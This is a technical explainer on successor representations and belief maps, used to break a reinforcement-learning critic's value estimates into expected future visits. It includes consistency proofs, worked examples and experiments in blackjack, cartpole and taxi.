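# Explaining a trained critic's values with belief maps and successor features

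## Value as expected future states multiplied by reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, uses rewards to learn how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward (a number, possibly zero or negative) and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Many agents contain a critic, a learned function that estimates how much reward will follow from a state, or from an action in that state. In some designs the critic scores the actions chosen by a separate policy. In others, such as Q-learning, the policy picks the action with the highest estimate.

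A critic's value estimate is a single number. A critic might output 0.81 because a single reward lies two steps ahead, or because a large reward and a large penalty further on nearly cancel. This ambiguity matters when trying to work out what a trained agent is pursuing. One family of methods rewrites the estimate as a sum over future states, multiplying the expected number of visits to each state by the reward there. The algebra is short and exact, but it is much less clear whether the resulting list of states and expected visits describes the critic's number, the agent's behaviour, the training run, or something going on inside the critic.

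### Discounting, critics and bootstrapping

An example environment has three states in a row: start, key and goal. The agent's policy always moves it to the next state, and the episode ends after the goal. The reward is 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere.

Reinforcement learning usually counts later rewards for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 two steps away counts as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The value of a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards, under a given policy:

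$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

In the example, the values are 0.81 for the start, 0.9 for the key and 1 for the goal. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. A critic is a learned approximation of V or Q.

A critic could learn by waiting for each episode to finish and averaging the totals. Most use bootstrapping instead, which means moving the estimate for a state towards the reward just received plus the discounted current estimate for the next state. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, write the update as

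$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

where s′ is the next state and α is a learning rate. Suppose the critic is a table of three numbers, all zero at first, and α = 1. The table then develops as follows.

| After episode | Start | Key | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The reward propagates back by one state per episode. When the start's entry changes, the update uses only the number stored for the key, not the goal, so the finished table doesn't record that the 0.81 came from the goal. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, describe the Q-value as "a bottleneck on the information exposed". Bootstrapping is a large part of the reason, because each state is updated from its successor's total, without a breakdown of what produced it.

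Without a breakdown of each value into expected future states and rewards, the critic is also slow to adjust when rewards change. If the reward at the goal doubles, the critic corrects the goal's entry on the next visit, but the start's entry stays at 0.81 until the agent has walked the route at least two more times. Someone who had the breakdown could correct the start's entry immediately.

### The successor representation

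The breakdown follows from the definition of value by reordering a sum. The reward at time t is the reward of whichever state the agent occupies at time t. So one can write it as a sum over all states s′ of R(s′) times an indicator that equals 1 if s_t = s′ and 0 otherwise. Substitute that into the definition and pull R(s′), which does not depend on time, out of the expectation:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s'), \qquad M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{I}\{s_t = s'\} \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

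M(s, s′), the occupancy of s′ from s, is the expected number of future visits to s′, with later visits discounted. The full table M is the successor representation. With the rewards in a vector r, the first equation becomes V = Mr.

M also has a closed form. Let P be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the policy. The probability of being in s′ after t steps is then the corresponding entry of P multiplied by itself t times, so

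$$M = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}$$

The last step holds because multiplying the series by (I − γP) cancels every term except the identity matrix I. (For γ below 1 the series converges.) In the example P moves start to key and key to goal, and its last row is all zeros because the episode ends there. The inverse is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0.81 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

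The start state's row is (1, 0.9, 0.81), which represents visits to the start now, the key one step later and the goal a step after that, discounted by 0.9 per step. Multiplying each entry by the matching reward in (0, 0, 1) and adding the results gives a value of 0.81. The row also includes the visit to the key, which the critic's value alone doesn't show.

Papers differ on whether the current state counts as a visit. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, count it, as in the matrix above. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in their review *Predictive representations*, start counting at the next state, which would make the start's row (0, 1, 0.9) and its value 0.9. Both conventions are valid, but multiplying a map in one by rewards in the other gives the wrong value.

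An occupancy can exceed 1, unlike a probability, because an agent can return to a state many times. In a small example maze from Carvalho and colleagues, a randomly moving agent has an occupancy of 5.97 for a square close to where it stands. A successor representation is specific to a policy as well as an environment, and M can differ greatly between policies. In the same maze, one square on the shortest path to the goal has an occupancy of 0.16 under the random policy and 0.66 under the optimal one.

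An agent can learn M without knowing P. Like value, occupancy can be written recursively, as one visit to the current state plus the discounted occupancies from the next state. The same bootstrapped update therefore works for M, except that each step updates a whole row instead of a single number.

Dayan introduced the idea in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993) as a good way to represent states to a learning algorithm, not as a method of explanation. He argued that learning about one state should carry over to another to the extent that the two have similar successors. A row of M describes a state by its successors. Later authors were mostly interested in flexibility. Russek and colleagues simulated an agent that learned M while wandering a maze at random. They then repeatedly placed it on a rewarded square, without letting it walk there. When they returned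 it to the entrance, the agent multiplied its old M by the new rewards and got values that pointed along the shortest path. An agent with only bootstrapped values had learned nothing about how to reach the reward.

The same agent failed when the maze itself changed. Russek and colleagues added a barrier and let the agent discover it only from the adjacent square. The agent updated the row of M for that square, but the rows for squares further back still included visits through the blocked gap, so from the entrance it headed for the barrier. M can therefore be used with new rewards at once, but a change in the transitions leaves some of its rows out of date, and those rows still produce definite values.

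### Successor features

A table with a row and a column for every state is out of the question for an agent that sees camera images. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced states with features. Let φ be a vector of d numbers describing a transition from s to s′ under action a, and suppose that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them:

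$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w$$

The weights w are the same everywhere. Substituting this into the definition of Q and taking w outside the expectation gives

$$Q(s,a) = \psi(s,a)^\top w, \qquad \psi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{i-t} \phi_{i+1} \,\middle|\, S_t = s, A_t = a\right]$$

where φ_{i+1} is the feature vector of the transition from step i to step i+1. The components of ψ are the successor features, each the expected discounted total of one feature. If there is one feature per possible transition, equal to 1 when that transition happens and 0 otherwise, ψ is a table of discounted counts again, and the successor representation turns out to be a special case. Each component is also a general value function, a value function that accumulates some chosen quantity in place of reward.

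In the running example, we could use two features, being in the key state and being in the goal. Then w = (0, 1), the start state has ψ = (0.9, 0.81), and their dot product is 0.81, as before.

Barreto and colleagues point out that writing the reward as a linear function of features loses no generality, because one of the features could be the reward itself. But if reward is the only feature, w is 1 and ψ is identical to Q, so the decomposition is exact but contains no information beyond Q. They also observe that if only a few transitions carry reward, there is no point in having more features than rewarded transitions. That is right for computing value, but it would exclude the key from the example, and someone asking how the agent gets its reward would want to see the key. How much ψ can explain therefore depends on who chose φ and for what purpose.

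Barreto and colleagues used successor features for transfer, which means reusing what an agent learned on one task when the rewards change. The agent stores ψ for each policy it has learned. For a new task, it estimates the new w by ordinary regression, recomputes the values of all its old policies with one multiplication each, and takes the action with the highest value among them. Barreto and colleagues tested this on a sequence of 250 navigation tasks in four connected rooms, where the rewards for picking up three classes of object changed from task to task. Average return was more than double that of a rival method that also reused old policies. Agents that learned their own features performed well sooner than the agent with hand-specified features that predicted reward exactly. Barreto and colleagues tentatively suggest that the learned features gave a denser training signal because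 they were active over most of the environment. That is useful for transfer, but it makes the features hard to name.

Successor features are still used mainly for transfer. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) describe earlier work this way in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, and they apply successor features to agents whose environment drifts over time.

### During training or afterwards

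Yau, Russell and Hadfield designed their belief map for explanation. It is a table, H, that holds the expected discounted visits to every state-action pair, starting from each state and action. The learning algorithm updates H in step with the Q-values. H closely resembles an action-by-action version of M, as Yau and colleagues acknowledge. They add a guarantee that the map is consistent with the Q-values the agent has learned, even when those values are still wrong.

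The guarantee depends on having the map in place while the critic trains. Often, only a finished critic is available. One can still freeze it, let the agent act, record which states it visits, and learn successor features from those records. This post hoc fit uses new experience gathered by the final policy, whereas the critic learned its values from older experience gathered by a succession of earlier, worse policies. The resulting table can therefore have the same shape and column labels as one built during training but describe different experience.

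### Four senses of faithful

A decomposition is *true to the value* if multiplying it by the rewards reproduces the critic's output. Yau and colleagues call this consistency. It is easy to check, but it is a very weak test in the three-state example because the rewards are (0, 0, 1), so the product depends only on the third entry of the row. The correct row (1, 0.9, 0.81) passes, and so does (1, 0, 0.81), in which the agent never goes near the key. Real methods can have the same weakness. Chua and colleagues train ψ with a loss that depends on ψ only through its product with w, so the loss alone does not force any component of ψ to equal the expected total of its feature. This is not a problem when the goal is performance, but it would be if ψ were used as an explanation.

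To be *true to the policy*, the entries have to match the visits that the agent will go on to make. The row that skips the key fails this test. A row can also pass this test and fail the first one. After the second episode in the table above, the critic's value for the start is still 0, although the agent reaches the goal every time. The agent's real occupancies are (1, 0.9, 0.81), which give a value of 0.81 when multiplied by the rewards. With those rewards, no row can match both the critic and the agent. Whenever a critic's value differs from its own estimate one step later, a mismatch known as the Bellman residual, a post hoc fit has to depart from the critic, the policy or the rewards.

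Now suppose that someone locks the door between key and goal after the critic has finished training. The agent walks to the key and stays there, so its occupancies from the start become (1, 9, 0), where the 9 is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on. Without retraining, the critic still outputs 0.81. A map learned alongside it still has the row (1, 0.9, 0.81), which no longer predicts where the agent will go but correctly explains where the 0.81 came from. Such a map is *true to the history*, meaning that it records the experience that produced the number. Yau and colleagues claim this sense for belief maps, which they say show what the agent learned in training "rather than the behaviour of the agent at test time". Someone debugging the critic needs the old row, while someone about to deploy the agent needs the new one.

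The M of Russek and colleagues' randomly exploring agent becomes outdated even though no door is locked. M records random exploration, and the agent stops exploring randomly as soon as it acts on the values that M gives. Conversely, an engineer could type 0.81, 0.9 and 1 into the table by hand. A fit to the agent's behaviour would then match the value and the policy, but it could not describe any training experience because there was none.

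The most demanding sense is *true to the computation*, which requires the critic's network to represent the expected visits and use them to compute its output. The three-number table doesn't do this, because it only looks up an entry. A neural network could also reach the right values without representing the key, by estimating the number of steps to the goal, n, and outputting 0.9 to the power n. The row (1, 0.9, 0.81) would then be correct about the number and the behaviour, and perhaps about the training run, but it would not describe anything inside that network. Yau and colleagues state that they "do not try to understand the internal computations" behind a Q-value.

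A critic built as a product of ψ and w does compute its output from ψ, whatever ψ contains. If its ψ for the start had settled at (1, 0, 0.81), the decomposition would describe the computation correctly and give the right value, but it would still be wrong about where the agent goes. For an ordinary critic, the outputs alone cannot show whether it computes value this way. The network that counts steps and a network that represents the key give the same three numbers in the same three states, so telling them apart requires changing the environment or looking inside the network.

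## Learning a belief map while the critic trains

Yau and colleagues make a small change to an ordinary reinforcement learning program. Whenever the program updates a Q-value, Q(s, a), it also updates the matching row of the belief map, H(s, a), by the same rule. The row holds the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair. Nothing in the learning algorithm depends on H, so deleting it halfway through training would not change the agent's actions.

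### The update rules

In Q-learning, the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, receives reward $r_t$ and arrives in $s_{t+1}$. The algorithm looks up the greedy action there, a*, which is the action with the highest Q-value. It then moves the old entry a fraction α of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of a*:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a^*)\right)$$

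The update for the belief map is

$$\mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma\, \mathbf{H}(s_{t+1},a^*)\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ is a row with a 1 in the column of the pair just visited and 0 everywhere else. A marker for the visit has taken the place of the reward, and the rest of the rule is the same. The program still has to take a* from the Q-values, because H contains no information about which outcomes are good. When an episode ends there is no next state, and both γ terms are zero.

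The update for H contains no reward, so the rows start to fill before the agent has found any reward. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, list this as an advantage of learning successor tables in general. Errors in predicting states drive the update, as *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019) describes for the successor representation.

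A Monte Carlo critic doesn't bootstrap. It waits until the episode ends at time T and then uses the rewards that actually followed:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha \sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

$$\mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha \sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\, \mathbf{1}_{s_k,a_k}$$

(The published rule for H discounts by γ to the power t instead, which would break the match with Q whenever γ is below 1. It is a misprint with no consequences for the reported Monte Carlo results, all of which use γ = 1.)

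The Monte Carlo and Q-learning maps can differ even after long training, because the agent explores. According to *Supplementary Materials for ‘What Did You Think Would Happen?’* by Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), the agents start by acting entirely at random, and by the end still do so 5% of the time in blackjack and 10% in cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. A Monte Carlo row counts the visits those random actions led to, while a Q-learning row is updated as if the agent acted greedily from $s_{t+1}$ onward.

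Double Q-learning needs two maps. Plain Q-learning tends to overestimate values, because the highest of several noisy estimates is often one that is too high. The double version keeps two tables, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$, picks one at random to update, and uses the other to evaluate the next action. When it picks A, the greedy action $a^A$ comes from $Q^A$ but its value comes from $Q^B$. The old Q-value and the old row of the map then each move a fraction α of the way towards a target:

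$$\text{target for } Q^A:\quad r_t + \gamma\, Q^B(s_{t+1},a^A)$$

$$\text{target for } \mathbf{H}^A:\quad \mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma\, \mathbf{H}^B(s_{t+1},a^A)$$

The two belief maps are updated with the same crossing as the Q-tables. If the agent acts on the average of the two Q-tables, the average of the two maps is the right one to look at, because multiplying a map by the rewards is linear.

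A full belief map has an entry for every pair of Q-values, so the memory it needs grows with the square of their number. Cartpole, divided into 162 states with two actions each, has 324 Q-values, so its full map has 324 × 324 = 104,976 entries. Taxi, a grid world in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, has 500 states and six actions, which makes 3,000 Q-values and nine million map entries. The method suits only problems where the number of state-action pairs is not huge, as Yau and colleagues acknowledge in their paper and one of its conference reviewers noted.

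### The consistency theorem

Let R be the table of rewards, with one entry R(s, a) per state-action pair, and write ⟨H(s, a), R⟩ for the sum of the entries of H(s, a), each multiplied by the matching reward. Yau and colleagues prove that

$$\langle \mathbf{H}(s,a), R\rangle = Q(s,a)$$

for every state and action after every update. The proof is by induction on the number of updates. Before the first update both tables contain only zeros, so the equality holds. Suppose that it holds for all pairs after update i − 1. Update i changes one entry of Q and one row of H, and for that row

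$$\begin{aligned}
\langle \mathbf{H}_i(s_t,a_t), R\rangle &= \left\langle (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{H}_{i-1}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma\, \mathbf{H}_{i-1}(s_{t+1},a^*)\right),\, R\right\rangle \\
&= (1-\alpha)\,Q_{i-1}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left\langle \mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma\, \mathbf{H}_{i-1}(s_{t+1},a^*),\, R\right\rangle \\
&= (1-\alpha)\,Q_{i-1}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(r_t + \gamma\, Q_{i-1}(s_{t+1},a^*)\right) \\
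&= Q_i(s_t,a_t)
\end{aligned}$$

(The third line of the published proof lacks its γ. The supplement's proof for double Q-learning, which is otherwise almost identical, has it.)

The proof uses each condition of the theorem at a specific step. The starting point requires zero initial values. The second line can become the Q-learning update only if both tables use the same α. The third line replaces ⟨1, R⟩ with $r_t$, which is valid if the reward for a given action in a given state is always the same. The last line follows only if Q and H learn from the same transition and continue with the same greedy action. The argument for Monte Carlo learning is shorter because it involves no next-state row.

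The proof holds even if the critic hasn't converged, the agent hasn't explored enough, and no Q-value is close to correct. In the cartpole experiments, Yau and colleagues multiplied the finished maps by the rewards and recovered the Q-tables to within floating-point error, for both Q-learning and Monte Carlo.

Blier and colleagues prove the same result for state values. There the policy is fixed, so no greedy action is involved, and the update for the successor representation M is

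$$M(s,\cdot) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,M(s,\cdot) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_s + \gamma\, M(s',\cdot)\right)$$

V = MR at every step if the reward is deterministic and V and M both start at zero, use the same learning rate and train on the same transitions. This version is small enough to work through by hand.

### Three episodes by hand

We reuse the chain of start, key and goal, with a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, but set the learning rate to 0.5. The agent updates each state when leaving it, so in each episode it updates start, then key, then goal.

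| After episode | Start: value | Start: row | Key: value | Key: row | Goal: value | Goal: row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| 2 | 0 | (0.75, 0.225, 0) | 0.225 | (0, 0.75, 0.225) | 0.75 | (0, 0, 0.75) |
| 3 | 0.10125 | (0.875, 0.45, 0.10125) | 0.45 | (0, 0.875, 0.45) | 0.875 | (0, 0, 0.875) |

The start's row in the third episode is the sum of three pieces. Half of its old row is (0.375, 0.1125, 0). Half of the marker for the current visit is (0.5, 0, 0). Half of 0.9 times the key's row from after the second episode is (0, 0.3375, 0.10125). The sum is (0.875, 0.45, 0.10125). Multiplying it by the rewards (0, 0, 1) gives 0.10125, which matches the critic's value for the start.

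The agent's real occupancies are (1, 0.9, 0.81). The learned entries are seven eighths, one half and one eighth of those numbers, so entries for states further ahead lag more. The lag comes from bootstrapping rather than the agent's behaviour, since the agent has gone through the key to the goal in every episode. After three episodes, a Monte Carlo critic with the same learning rate would have the row (0.875, 0.7875, 0.70875), with every entry at seven eighths of its final size, and a value of 0.70875. Its map would also be consistent. The two maps differ because the critics used the same experience differently.

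A reward vector with a single 1 tests only one column of M. Giving the key state a penalty of 1, so that the rewards are (0, −1, 1), tests a second column as well. The transitions are the same, and so is M, so the theorem gives a start value of −0.45 + 0.10125 = −0.34875. Running the value updates directly gives the same number. The correct value is −0.9 + 0.81 = −0.09, so the critic's value for the start is far too low at this stage. The start state's row of M shows that the nearby penalty has reached the start at half its correct weight, and the more distant reward at only an eighth. An engineer who saw only the value could not distinguish this partly trained critic from one that had converged on a bad outcome.

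### When a condition fails

Suppose the map uses a learning rate of 1 while the critic keeps 0.5. After three episodes, the start's row is (1, 0.9, 0.81), which exactly matches the agent's behavior. Multiplying this row by the original rewards gives 0.81, eight times the critic's estimate. Someone who trusted this map would wrongly conclude that the critic's value for the start already reflected the full discounted reward ahead.

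The order of updates matters as well. If the program stores each episode and updates M backwards from the goal but V forwards, both with a rate of 0.5, the start's row becomes (0.875, 0.61875, 0.405). The data and the rate are the same, but the product is now four times too large. Blier and colleagues derive much faster ways to learn M than the ordinary update. An ordinary update extends the known paths through the environment by one step, whereas their Bellman–Newton update joins known paths together and can double their length, though they add that it copes less well with noisy samples. This helps anyone who wants accurate occupancies, but a map learned this way would learn faster than a critic trained by ordinary bootstrapping, and so would stop matching it.

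The proof has H continue with the greedy action a*, but any action tied for the highest Q-value would also work, because its row has the same product with the rewards. If H continued with an action that had a lower Q-value, the product would pick up that lower value and the equality would fail. The rows of tied actions may be quite different, with one leading through the left-hand corridor and the other through the right. Consistency then doesn't determine which row belongs in the map. A similar ambiguity underlies the claim by Yau and colleagues that nobody can recover the map from the Q-values after training.

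**Initial values.** Programmers often start a critic with high values because an agent that overestimates untried actions will try them. If all three states in the chain start at 1 and M starts at zero as before, then after three episodes of the original task the critic's value for the start state is 0.8675, while the row still gives 0.10125. The difference of 0.76625 is what remains of the initial 1s and doesn't come from any reward.

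An extra column can keep track of this remainder. Call it b, let b(s) start at the state's initial value, and update it with the usual rule but without any marker for the current visit:

$$b(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,b(s) + \alpha\gamma\, b(s')$$

Then V = MR + b after every update, by the same induction as before. Initially, MR is zero and b equals V, and at each update the changes in MR and b add up to the change in V. For Q-learning, the column b has one entry per state-action pair, and the next entry is the one for a*. In the chain, the start state's b goes from 1 to 0.95, then 0.9025, then 0.76625, which accounts for the whole gap between V and MR.

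The column shows that 88% of the value 0.8675 is left over from initialisation. Without this information, a developer might think learning had nearly finished, because 0.8675 seems close to the correct 0.81. For an action that the agent has never tried, b still equals the full initial value and the row of H is empty.

One could also restore equality by starting M at non-zero values that give the right product, such as a 1 in the goal column of every row. After three episodes the start's row would be (0.875, 0.45, 0.8675) and the product would match the critic exactly. But the map would then represent the critic's optimistic initial values as visits to the goal, at a higher rate than the agent could achieve. The extra column avoids this by keeping the part of the value that came from initialization separate from the part that came from experience.

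**Changing rewards.** Let the initial values be zero again, and suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 in the first episode and 2 from the second onwards. After three episodes the critic's value for the goal is 1.625. The goal's row has 0.875 in the goal column, which gives 0.875 when multiplied by a reward of 1 and 1.75 when multiplied by a reward of 2, so neither reward reproduces the critic's value. Splitting the column by the reward received fixes this. The row then holds 0.125 for visits that gave 1 and 0.75 for visits that gave 2, and 0.125 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.625. The start's row has 0.10125 in the column for visits that gave 1 and nothing in the column for visits that gave 2, so the critic's value for the start rests entirely on a reward the goal no longer gives.

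Random rewards cause the same problem. If the policy is fixed and the noise in the rewards is independent of where the agent goes, the product of M and the average rewards equals the critic's value on average over many runs, but not in any particular run. Blackjack is an example, since the same hand and decision can win or lose. Yau and colleagues recovered the Q-table for blackjack from a "proxy reward map", which tracks the reward outcomes of actions, rather than from state visits alone.

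### Linear critics and neural networks

Most critics are too large for tables. The next simplest design is a linear critic, which describes each state-action pair by a feature vector ξ(s, a) and computes Q as the dot product of ξ with learned parameters θ. A linear map can use the same features. It computes successor features as ψ(s, a) = Gξ(s, a), where G is a learned matrix. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contains a proof that the two stay in step. Let the reward be exactly linear in the features, r = ξ·w. For an observed transition the targets are

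$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} b(s',a')\,Q(s',a'), \qquad \vec{y} = \xi + \gamma \sum_{a'} b(s',a')\,\psi(s',a')$$

Here b(s′, a′) is the weight that the algorithm gives to each next action (it has nothing to do with the column b above). In Q-learning it is 1 for the greedy action and 0 for the others. In Expected SARSA, a method for evaluating a given policy, it is the policy's probability of each action. The updates, with the error signs that the paper prints in reverse put right, are

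$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(y - \theta^\top\xi)\,\xi, \qquad G \leftarrow G + \alpha\,(\vec{y} - G\xi)\,\xi^\top$$

If θ = Gᵀw before the update, multiplying the vector target by w turns ξ into r and each ψ(s′, a′) into Q(s′, a′), so w·y⃗ = y. Multiplying the update for G by w therefore gives the update for θ, and θ = Gᵀw still holds afterward. Because this equality is between the parameters, the map and the critic agree for every state and action, including ones the agent has never encountered. The table is the special case in which ξ has a single 1 marking the current state-action pair.

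The starting condition here is θ₀ = G₀ᵀw. Setting both θ₀ and G₀ to zero satisfies it, but so do many other choices. As in the chain, an arbitrary G₀ that satisfies the condition adds visits that never happened. The extra column also carries over, as a parameter vector that starts at θ₀ while G₀ starts at zero. This vector learns by the same rule, but its target is only the discounted next term, so it tracks how much of θ is left over from initialisation.

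The reward must be linear in the critic's own features, which is a stronger requirement than any in the tabular theorem. If the features cannot distinguish the key from the goal, no w gives one of them a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1. The paper also points out that linear bootstrapping is not guaranteed to converge to an optimal solution. Successor features learned by the same rule have the same problem, so the critic and its map can both be wrong while remaining perfectly consistent with each other.

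The proof fails for deep networks. Yau and colleagues train one network for Q and another for H. They move the H network's output towards the marker for the current pair plus γ times the same network's output for the next state and the greedy action. The induction has no base case, because nothing ensures that two randomly initialised networks agree at the start.

Even if the critic and map networks were consistent at the start, they would diverge during training. In a table, an update changes one row by an amount proportional to the error. A gradient step in a neural network changes the outputs for many states at once, by amounts that depend on the network's parameters, so two networks with different layers will spread the same correction differently. The cartpole critic has hidden layers of 128 and 512 units, while the map network has 512, 1,024 and 2,048. Yau and colleagues also trained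 the critic with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to its past gradients, so the same nominal learning rate does not give both networks the same rate in the theorem's sense. They used a loss that limits the influence of large errors, and they clipped the gradients. All three methods are sensible ways to stabilise training, but they break the linearity the proof relies on.

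In cartpole, the critic's network takes four numbers describing the cart and pole, while the map's network takes one of the 162 cells. Two slightly different positions in the same cell can get different Q-values from the critic but must get the same map, so training cannot make the products match the critic's Q-values everywhere. The deep maps are best thought of as approximations with no guaranteed bound on their error.

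### What the map records

Unrolling the updates shows what is in a consistent map. With zero initial values, every Q-value in a table is a weighted sum of rewards that the agent has already received,

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_j c_j\, r_j$$

where j runs over all past steps and the weight $c_j$ depends on the learning rate, the discounting and the route by which bootstrapping carried that reward to (s, a). An entry of H(s, a) is the sum of the weights $c_j$ over the steps at which the agent visited that entry's state-action pair. The map is thus a record of past experience, sorted by place and weighted as the critic weighted it. It is expected future visits only in the sense that Q is expected future reward: both are estimates that the algorithm has built from the past.

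By the end of the third episode in the chain, the agent has collected three rewards, but only the first has affected the start's value. The critic added half of that reward to the goal's value in the first episode, 0.45 of that amount to the key's value in the second, and 0.45 of that to the start's value in the third. The first reward therefore has a weight of 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.10125 in the start's value, and the other two have a weight of zero. The map shows the total of 0.10125 under "goal" but not which episode it came from. Showing the episode would need a column for every step of training.

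A row may also mix futures from different policies, because the greedy action can change during training. Suppose a state leads to a junction where the greedy action has long been to turn left, and the state's row has 0.9 in the column for turning left there. Then the agent finds something better on the right, and the greedy action switches. After one more update with a learning rate of 0.5, the row has 0.45 for turning left and about 0.45 for turning right. The row now describes neither the old greedy policy, which always turned left, nor the new one, which always turns right. It does correctly describe the critic's value for that state, which is currently based half on the old route and half on the new one.

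A conference reviewer asked Yau and colleagues what their maps add to simply running the trained policy and recording the states it visits. After their reply, the reviewer accepted that the two can differ when the agent's implicit picture of the environment is wrong, and thought this probably matters in practice, but wanted more experiments on realistic cases. The chain after three episodes supports the point that they can differ. A simulation there would return (1, 0.9, 0.81), which is an accurate forecast but does not explain the value of 0.10125. The size of the difference in a well-trained critic has to be measured, and it should be close to zero for a table that has converged in a stable environment.

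The weights $c_j$ are part of the training calculation. The finished Q-table doesn't contain them, and the critic doesn't use them when it looks up a value. Although Q affects H through the choice of a*, H has no effect on Q. A consistent H is therefore no evidence about the critic's internal computation, which Yau and colleagues don't address.

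## What belief maps showed in blackjack, cartpole and taxi

In 2020 Yau and colleagues tried belief maps on three small tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments. The largest, taxi, has only 500 states. Their consistency theorem covers tabular critics on any task, so the experiments matter mainly for showing what a person can learn from a map beyond what the critic's value and the agent's behaviour already show.

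### Blackjack

In blackjack the player sees their own card total and one of the dealer's cards, and chooses to hit (take another card) or stick. A player whose total goes over 21 is bust and loses at once. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. To handle the random rewards, Yau and colleagues added four outcome states (win, lose, draw and bust), so that the reward depends only on the state the game reaches. They trained the agent for 500,000 episodes with a learning rate of 0.1.

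With γ = 1, the outcome entries of a well-trained row are estimated probabilities, and the Q-value is the probability of winning minus the probabilities of losing and going bust. A Q-value of −0.5 could mean that the agent expects to stick and lose three games in four, or that it expects to hit, go bust half the time and otherwise break even. The row distinguishes these cases. It also shows the dealer's visible card staying the same throughout, which puzzled one reviewer, but in blackjack the dealer shows one card and then the player acts.

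If the learning rate stays at 0.1, the map's entries never settle, even after half a million episodes. Each update gives the latest game a weight of 10%, so the last 22 updates of a row carry 90% of its weight. The entry for an outcome with a true probability of 0.54 would keep fluctuating around 0.54 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The critic's value fluctuates with the map, so the two remain consistent. But a difference between two rows, such as bust probabilities of 0.45 and 0.6, might be due only to luck in the last couple of dozen hands.

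The most informative blackjack result comes from an agent that Yau and colleagues deliberately trained badly, with only a small, fixed replay buffer (a store of past transitions) to learn from. The map shows that this agent sticks early because it mistakenly expects to go bust if it hits. They compared the map with a forward simulation, which runs the trained agent in the real game and records the states it reaches. Those states come from the real game, so they don't reveal the agent's mistake. In an example they sent to the reviewers, the agent made the opposite error and had learned that hitting on 15 always leads to 20.

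A small buffer can easily produce either belief. With an endless deck and no ace counted as 11, a hit on 15 makes 20 one time in 13 and goes bust seven times in 13. Suppose the buffer has three such hits for each of the ten cards the dealer might show. The probability that all three go bust is (7/13)³, or about 0.16, so one or two of the ten entries will typically contain only busts. For those entries, the critic's value for hitting converges to −1. Sticking can't be worse than that, so the agent sticks. A simulation that forced it to hit would show a bust slightly more than half the time, so watching it wouldn't reveal that the critic predicts a certain bust. The belief map is wrong about the game's odds because it accurately reflects the hits in the buffer.

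### Cartpole and the deep belief map

Yau and colleagues divided cartpole's continuous positions and speeds into 162 cells. The belief maps they obtained differ from a simulated run of the same agent.

Some difference should appear even with a table, because a cell groups situations with different futures. Suppose that runs entering cell B from cell A always continue to C, while an equal number of runs enter B from elsewhere and always continue to D. Monte Carlo learning uses whole episodes, so its row for A includes visits to C and none to D. Q-learning builds the row for A from the row for B, which is split evenly between C and D. Its map for A therefore includes a route through D that no run from A has ever taken. This map is right for the Q-learning critic, whose value for A depends on what happened at D, but it does not forecast where runs from A will go.

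In cartpole, multiplying the belief map by the rewards reveals little about whether the map puts visits in the right columns. The environment gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, so the product is the sum of the row, and moving all the visits from the centre of the track to the edge would not change it. The numerical match that Yau and colleagues report for the cartpole tables confirms that they implemented the updates correctly, but the guarantee that each visit is in the right column has to come from the theorem.

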